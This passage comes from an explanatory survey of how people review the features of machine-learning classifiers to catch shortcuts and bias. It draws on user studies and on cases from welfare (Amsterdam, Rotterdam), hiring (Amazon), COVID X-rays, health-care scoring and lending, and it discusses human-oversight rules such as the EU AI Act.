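The last sum adds the same penalty for every unit of weight, however small the weight already is. If a feature improves the fit too little to offset this penalty, its weight becomes exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ removes more features. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than two points with only 20 to 30 features per class.

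The table shows why the top of a long list can mislead. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy using only the features with the largest weights (ten per class for photographs, five for sentences), then using only the remaining features.

| Task | Last layer | All features | Largest only | Rest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
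| Positive or negative sentences | Ordinary | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Positive or negative sentences | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

For the sentences, the ordinary network's five largest features did little better than chance, and its smaller features accounted for almost all of its performance. Someone who read only the five largest would have learned almost nothing about how the network decides. In the sparse network, the five largest features accounted for all of the performance.

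Shorter lists also helped people predict what a network would do. Mechanical Turk workers saw pictures illustrating five features that a network used for a class, along with each feature's weight but not the name of the class. They picked which of three photographs the network would most strongly assign to that class. Over about 1,000 tasks, they were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

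This is good evidence that people understood the features, but they could predict a network's answer without knowing whether it was right. Hiding the class name kept them from using their general knowledge, which they would need to judge whether a feature is sensible.

### Dividing the work

Another experiment did ask for such judgements, split into small tasks. Wong and colleagues showed workers pictures from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. The workers said whether the pictures shared a visual pattern, described it, and marked for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. The researchers used two classes because pictures from one class have many things in common, most of which would be unrelated to the feature.

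Workers found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the ordinary one, and they marked a smaller share of the patterns as surroundings. The patterns marked as surroundings included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". The researchers then showed that adding fences and water to other photographs could change the network's answer to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", so the workers had identified features that the network used.

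Workers only had to answer a question that most people can answer by looking, without knowing the shortcut beforehand or judging the whole classifier. But a feature of the surroundings is not always a shortcut. Water is reasonable evidence of a snorkel when sorting holiday photographs, but bad evidence when looking for snorkels in a shop. A shortcut can also be a feature of the object itself, such as its colour when the training set happens to contain only red examples of a product. Somebody who knows how the classifier will be used still has to decide which features to reject.

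Workers could also help explain individual mistakes. For more than 30% of the sparse network's errors, the researchers could remove the error by switching off one feature. They showed workers the misclassified pictures next to an image illustrating the main feature behind the wrong answer, without naming any class. Workers said the feature matched the picture in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for randomly chosen features. In one case, a feature for red tips was behind a mistake about a picture of maracas, which suggests adding pictures of maracas without red tips to the training data.

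Reading a short list of features can also reveal the opposite of the expected flaw. An earlier toxic-comment classifier was known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and other researchers had trained a new version to correct this. Wong and colleagues examined a sparse copy of the new version and found that such words no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, but made up 43% of the words associated with features that counted as evidence against toxicity.

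The researchers checked this by adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse classifier had labelled correctly. It then labelled 74.4% of them as harmless. The ordinary version labelled 62.2% of the same comments as harmless, though its feature list had not made the problem obvious. Reading features worked here for people who knew which words deserved attention but not how the classifier used them.

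### What separates the successes from the failures

The main studies differ in several ways at once, so no single difference explains their results.

| Study | People | Did they know the flaw? | Sound or better classifier to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup choice | 100 lay people per display | No | Side by side | People were good at choosing the better one |
| Word removal | Lay people, ten in the first round | No, but they knew their task was to delete words | None | The classifier improved |
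| Wolves and huskies | 27 graduate students | No | None | Trust fell from 10 students to 3 |
| Dogs, 2020 | 54, mostly with experience | No | Rated separately | Shortcut classifier rated lower with two of three maps |
| Dogs, 2022 | 200, about half with experience | One group knew about possible shortcuts | Rated separately | Clear rejection only with TCAV and prior knowledge |
| Railway danger | 59 lay people | They had a general warning | None | 67.8% indifferent to the background |

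The successes most consistently involved flaws that people could see and separate from the rest of the input. "Posting" is a word that a person can point to and delete, and snow covers a distinct part of a picture. A blurred background has no clear outline, and people notice a repeated background only if they compare several pictures and understand what the repetition means.

The evidence that naming the flaw helps is less direct. In the Proto-RSet user study, people who knew that coloured squares were the problem removed many prototypes of squares, but the study had no uninformed group for comparison. The 2022 dog study had such a group, but telling people about the flaw seems to have also lowered their ratings of the sound classifier when they used TCAV. Naming a flaw does have a practical advantage, because reviewers then know which pictures and concepts to examine. The wolf study shows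 that people can sometimes notice a flaw without being told about it, at least if the explanation itself shows them the snow.

Choosing between two classifiers side by side is easier than judging each separately, because people do not have to decide how much suspicion is too much. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion averages 0 for a sound classifier and 1 for an unwanted one, and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Rejecting every classifier with a suspicion above 0.5 gives the right verdict 69% of the time. If the reviewer instead sees one of each and picks the less suspicious, the choice is right 76% of the time. If reviewers' cut-offs also vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, separate verdicts are right only 64% of the time, while the side-by-side choice is still right 76% of the time because it uses no cut-off.

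These figures are invented, but they suggest that reviewers should see several candidates together where possible. However, if both newsgroup classifiers had relied on message headers, participants would still have had to pick one. Reviewers therefore also need the option of rejecting every candidate, which again requires a standard of what is acceptable.

### What these experiments leave out

Müller and Klausing used a simulated classifier, which let them control which features their pictures repeated and ensured that the explanations were correct. Explanations of real classifiers may not be faithful, so a reviewer who understood the railway pictures perfectly might still misjudge a real classifier. But real reviewers may take the task more seriously than the participants did, since no trains or passengers depended on the participants' ratings.

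In the other studies, the classifiers were real, but the researchers usually chose the flaws. They had good reason to choose ones that a participant might see, such as snow or an unusual background, so the success rates may not apply to subtler shortcuts. The proportion of faulty classifiers was also unrealistically high. All the students in the wolf study saw a bad classifier, and four of the five conditions in the 2020 dog study were faulty. People who see mostly bad classifiers may become stricter than they would be in a job where most classifiers look fine.

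Studies with lay participants can show whether a display is easy to understand, but not whether a specialist would make a good decision with it. Anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but it took doctors to explain the asthma rule, and Müller and Klausing note that a train driver can draw conclusions from scenery that means nothing to other people. Specialists might therefore catch shortcuts that lay people miss. They might also think of a plausible explanation for a feature that is in fact a shortcut, which a lay person could not do.

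## Records of feature review in medicine, hiring, welfare and lending

Few records of feature reviews are public, and most describe failures. A team that drops a suspicious feature before launch and ships a working classifier has little reason to publish that. The cases below became known through a records request, anonymous employees, outside researchers and government complaints. They show how reviews go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often reviews succeed.

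### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The fullest record comes from Amsterdam, which began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in more than half of cases they found nothing wrong. The city wanted them to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of those. It gave journalists the code and documents, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what the journalists found.

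Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features. Like the 2015 pneumonia model, it was additive, so people could see how each feature affected the score. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description in the Algorithm Register, lists information about applicants' address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. Developers left out gender and nationality. They also left out postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnic group. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

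According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an *MIT Technology Review* article republished by the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the plan. The Participation Council, 15 people who represent welfare recipients, did not. After the council first saw the plan in autumn 2021, its objections led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council could not reject the model, and the city carried on.

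The city then tested the model on a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
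| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When groups differ in this way, a model that makes mistakes cannot be equal on every measure. The city chose the measure in the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst, and their rate was almost twice that of applicants with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

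The 15 features did not include nationality or sex, and several organisations had approved the design. The city found the bias only when it compared the model's outputs with the results of new investigations for each group.

To correct it, the developers kept the same features but changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others, and they did the opposite among cases that had not. Wrong flags then fell almost equally on the two groups, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But other gaps widened, and Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, did worse after the correction.

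In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. The Algorithm Register dates it from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. The bias reversed direction, as the next table shows.

| | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men | Men | Women |

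Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved investigation. More than half of the 3,400 past investigations in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flag only about 7% of people, so a cut-off of 0.56 was too low and the model flagged too many people. A higher cut-off would have fixed that. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed, because 1,600 applications probably produced few wrong flags in some groups.

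The project team wanted another twelve months, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Applications went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The earlier calculation assigned a value of zero to rejecting a candidate, but in Amsterdam the value of rejecting the model depended on how good the caseworkers were. The city kept postponing a promised report on their biases.

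### Seventeen variables in Rotterdam

Reviewers of a similar model in Rotterdam reached a different conclusion about age. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), that model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective impressions. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to rank welfare recipients and decide whom to re-examine.

Rotterdam said it had looked critically at whether the variables were useful and non-discriminatory, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. But the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. In 2021 Rotterdam's audit office warned that low literacy could serve as a proxy. The Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* records that the city has not used the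 model since the beginning of 2022.

A closer review followed after the model was gone. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, brought together five people, among them two from ombudsman's offices, two academics and an alderman from another city. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, report their verdict on 17 of the variables. They accepted six:

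- age
- missed appointments with the city
- reminders to supply information
- participation in a programme leading to work
- type of household
- the rule that lowers benefits for people who share a home

They rejected the other eleven, including postcode, gender, low literacy, number of children, ADHD, visits to a psychologist and assertiveness. They rejected postcode and low literacy because these can stand in for a person's origins, assertiveness because it is one official's opinion, and work experience in a given sector because its meaning changes each year with the labour market.

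Amsterdam and the Rotterdam commission both carefully reviewed almost the same kind of model, but they disagreed about age. Amsterdam had dropped it as a possible source of bias. The commission allowed it, pointing out that cities already exempt people over pension age from re-examination.

The commission's verdicts also depended on what would happen to the people selected. It assumed that re-examination was a strict and stressful check. If the city instead used the same model to contact people and help them correct their forms, El Aazani and colleagues would be more willing to accept variables such as low literacy, because these would then identify people who need help.

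Two of their recommendations concern the whole model. They considered XGBoost, the method Rotterdam used, too complex for this purpose, because it combines hundreds or thousands of decision trees and a city could not explain to residents why it had picked them. They also wanted cities to keep selecting some people at random, to get labelled cases that the model would not have chosen. If a city investigates only the people a model flags, it never learns about those the model misses, and its next training data will contain even more of the groups it already suspects. The advice was not binding, and Rotterdam had not asked for it.

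### Amazon's hiring models

At Amazon, the developers themselves objected to the features their recruiting tool used. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relies on five anonymous sources who knew the project. A team that began in 2014 built 500 models for particular jobs and places. The models checked for about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs and rated candidates from one to five stars. Most CVs from the previous ten years came from men.

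By 2015 Amazon had realised that the models did not rate men and women alike for technical jobs. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models so that these terms no longer counted, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. One of them said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

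A reviewer could easily miss that a verb of this kind is a proxy for gender, because it looks like evidence of energy or experience. A reviewer of 50,000 terms could delete the few that mention women and leave hundreds that are slightly more common among men. However, Dastin reports only that Amazon edited out the known terms, not how many rounds of editing there were or whether the preference for verbs appeared before or after them.

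Amazon also ended the project because the models often recommended unqualified people, with results that the sources described as almost random. Executives had lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company kept a much weaker version for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is therefore unclear whether any applicant lost a job because of the models. It is also unclear whether removing more features would have produced a usable model.

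### Chest X-rays in the pandemic

Outside researchers found the flaw in classifiers that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, for which many teams reported high accuracy in 2020. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such classifiers with the same kind of network and similar data. Their data contained 408 images of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images of other patients from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources, such as cropping or lettering, therefore also separated the COVID-19 patients from the others, as in fully ambiguous data.

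The rebuilt classifiers did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their performance on images from Spain. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models lost as much, and so did the original ones when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features responsible. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, and they also highlighted arrows and the edges of the image. An attribution map might highlight a conspicuous marker even if the classifier hardly uses it, as with the watermarks on the cat and dog images, so they tested the markers' effect by swapping them between positive and negative images. This changed the classifiers' outputs much more than swapping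 random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

The researchers also showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If men had COVID-19 more often than women in both places, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut and still pass a test in the new hospital. The classifiers had already lost half their performance, and the researchers concluded from the two results together that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance. A reviewer who sees which features a classifier uses could catch a shortcut that a test in another hospital would miss.

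The researchers did not produce a replacement. They recommended collecting images the way future users would, and predicting something closer to what a radiologist sees, such as severity. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models, and shortcuts were a major reason.

Later work checked the data instead of the classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can tell positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The tests found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. Reviewers can run this check before anyone trains a classifier, but it finds only the kinds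 of shortcut that somebody has built a detector for.

### A wrong target behind sensible features

A classifier can also go wrong without using any feature a reviewer would object to, because it predicts the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found this fault in a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

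The developers left race out of the algorithm's inputs and trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients' care costs less than that of other patients with the same needs, partly because of poorer access and mistrust of the health system. The algorithm predicted these lower costs correctly, and so rated Black patients as healthier than other patients who were equally sick.

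A reviewer would presumably have seen past diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital visits, all of which a doctor would want to consider and each of which would have pushed the score in the expected direction. In the pneumonia model, the effect of a badly matched target was visible in the asthma graph, but here it was spread over features that all looked right. To find the fault, a reviewer would have had to ask what the score was predicting and compare the score with a direct measure of illness.

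To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
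| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all three outcomes fairly well, but the share of Black patients almost doubles from the first model to the last. An accuracy score computed against cost would have favoured the first model. Independent experts at the actuaries' society used such a score to compare the ten most widely used algorithms.

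Doctors could correct for flaws in the score when deciding whom to enrol. The system enrolled the highest-scoring patients by default, but for anyone above the 55th percentile it showed doctors information from the patient's records and prompted them to consider enrolment. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been picked from the same group. Doctors corrected a little of the bias, though they saw one patient at a time and could not compare groups. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reports that Obermeyer later said no one had caught the fault, including the manufacturer, the hospitals and the doctors.

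The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping all the features and the training method but predicting a mixture of health and cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

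American discrimination law contains something like a request for another candidate. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, a claim about a hiring test can go through three steps:

1. The claimant shows that the test puts a group, such as women, at a significant disadvantage, even if nobody intended it.
2. The employer shows that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
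3. The claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm to the group, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Regulators and courts have applied similar reasoning to lending. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while another model predicts repayment about as well and approves 58% and 48%. A lender that knows about the second model will find it hard to argue that it needs the first. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that such alternatives often exist, because many models usually fit equally well, and that companies should have a duty to look for them before using a model.

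The search resembles feature review, but the lender judges features by how they affect the gap in approval rates between groups and may never ask whether a feature makes sense. It may try dropping or changing features one after another and keep a version of the model that narrows the gap without losing much accuracy. This would catch a bias spread over many harmless-looking features, which someone reading the feature list would miss, but not a shortcut that affects all groups equally.

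The monitoring of Upstart, an online lender, produced a rare public record of such a search. In 2020 a student borrowers' group criticised Upstart's use of information about applicants' colleges. Upstart then agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its models together with the borrowers' group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The firm found alternative models with smaller gaps between groups but somewhat lower measured accuracy. Upstart and the firm could not agree on how large a loss of accuracy would justify refusing an alternative, and the firm's final report in 2024 recorded an impasse. The firm could publish its findings but could not make Upstart change its model.

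In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She objected to a feature in its underwriting model, the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The feature has an obvious connection with repayment, but she said that it disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company had not tested for this.

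The legal basis for such checks weakened in 2025. In April the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended discrimination. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove this kind of claim from its regulation on equal credit. The employment statute still contains all three steps, since only Congress can change it, and states can apply their own laws, as Massachusetts did. In late 2026, a company that skips the search faces less legal risk from federal agencies than from private claimants and some states.

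### Who reviews a model, and who can refuse it

In companies, colleagues often review features by discussing them with each other. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people who worked with machine learning in industry. They distinguish model builders, model users and "model breakers", who know the subject and check whether a model behaves as it should. Breakers may be domain experts, product managers or auditors, and they need not know much about machine learning. They compare what the model has learned with what they believe about the subject. When the two differ, the builders have to decide whether the model or the breaker is mistaken.

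The Rotterdam commission and the doctors who explained the asthma rule did the same kind of work. Such interviews can show that these checks happen, but not how often a breaker's objection stops a model or how many sound models the checks have ruined.

Later interviews suggest that time pressure and incentives often make review harder. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams wanted to test how well their systems worked for different groups of people. They had little contact with the people affected or with subject experts, felt pressure to deploy at scale, and tended to put paying customers before marginalised groups. A team without access to a domain expert may have nobody who can judge the features.

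Refusing a model can also be risky for the person who does it. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues describe employees whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development. Their companies organised work around launches and rewarded quantifiable results. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees depended on. Those who raised a problem often did so at personal risk, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

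An organisation can give reviewers more protection by following the guidance on models that American bank regulators issued in 2011. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent of the developers. The regulators wrote that this depends on the reviewers' incentives, their competence, and whether they have enough influence for their objections to lead to changes. By this standard, Amsterdam's Participation Council was independent and had good reasons to examine the model closely, but it had little influence. The city's data scientists had the competence and access to the data, but they also wanted the project to continue.

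### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while these are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, for assessing creditworthiness and for deciding on welfare benefits. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
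- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override its output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must give this task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

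Article 14 deals mostly with single outputs, so it is closer to checking predictions than to feature review. An overseer who understands the system's limits might learn which features it relies on, but the article gives the overseer no right to demand a different model. Smart Check had this kind of human oversight. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would decide. The city also planned training against automation bias. The bias between groups still returned in the pilot, and the city found it by counting.

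### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee government algorithms, and argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can do harm. He concludes from empirical evidence that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight: they defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and often cannot tell which is which. He argues that requiring oversight that does not work gives a false sense of security, and that a government can use it to justify an algorithm it should never have adopted. When something goes wrong, the official who made the final decision can take the blame in place of those who bought or built the system.

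Green would require an agency to show in advance that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it.

One reply is that people sometimes do better than he allows. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in the United States where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare each score with their own information about the call. The doctors in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues also knew their patients, but the error there was moderate and affected a whole group, which made it hard to see in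 any one patient.

Other replies accept much of the criticism and propose ways to make oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (Laux, 2023) suggests designing the institution on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased, for example by having people make decisions jointly and by overseeing the overseers. These proposals would address the weak position of the reviewers in the interviews, but they would not give reviewers the knowledge of the task that they lack.

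Amsterdam's process partly matched what Green recommends. The city tested the model before using it, measured its caseworkers' bias for comparison, and ran a pilot that an elected official could end. Public approval was missing, because city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought that even a complete process would have missed the main question. The Pulitzer Center reports that he objected to judging people by data about past behaviour at all, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.
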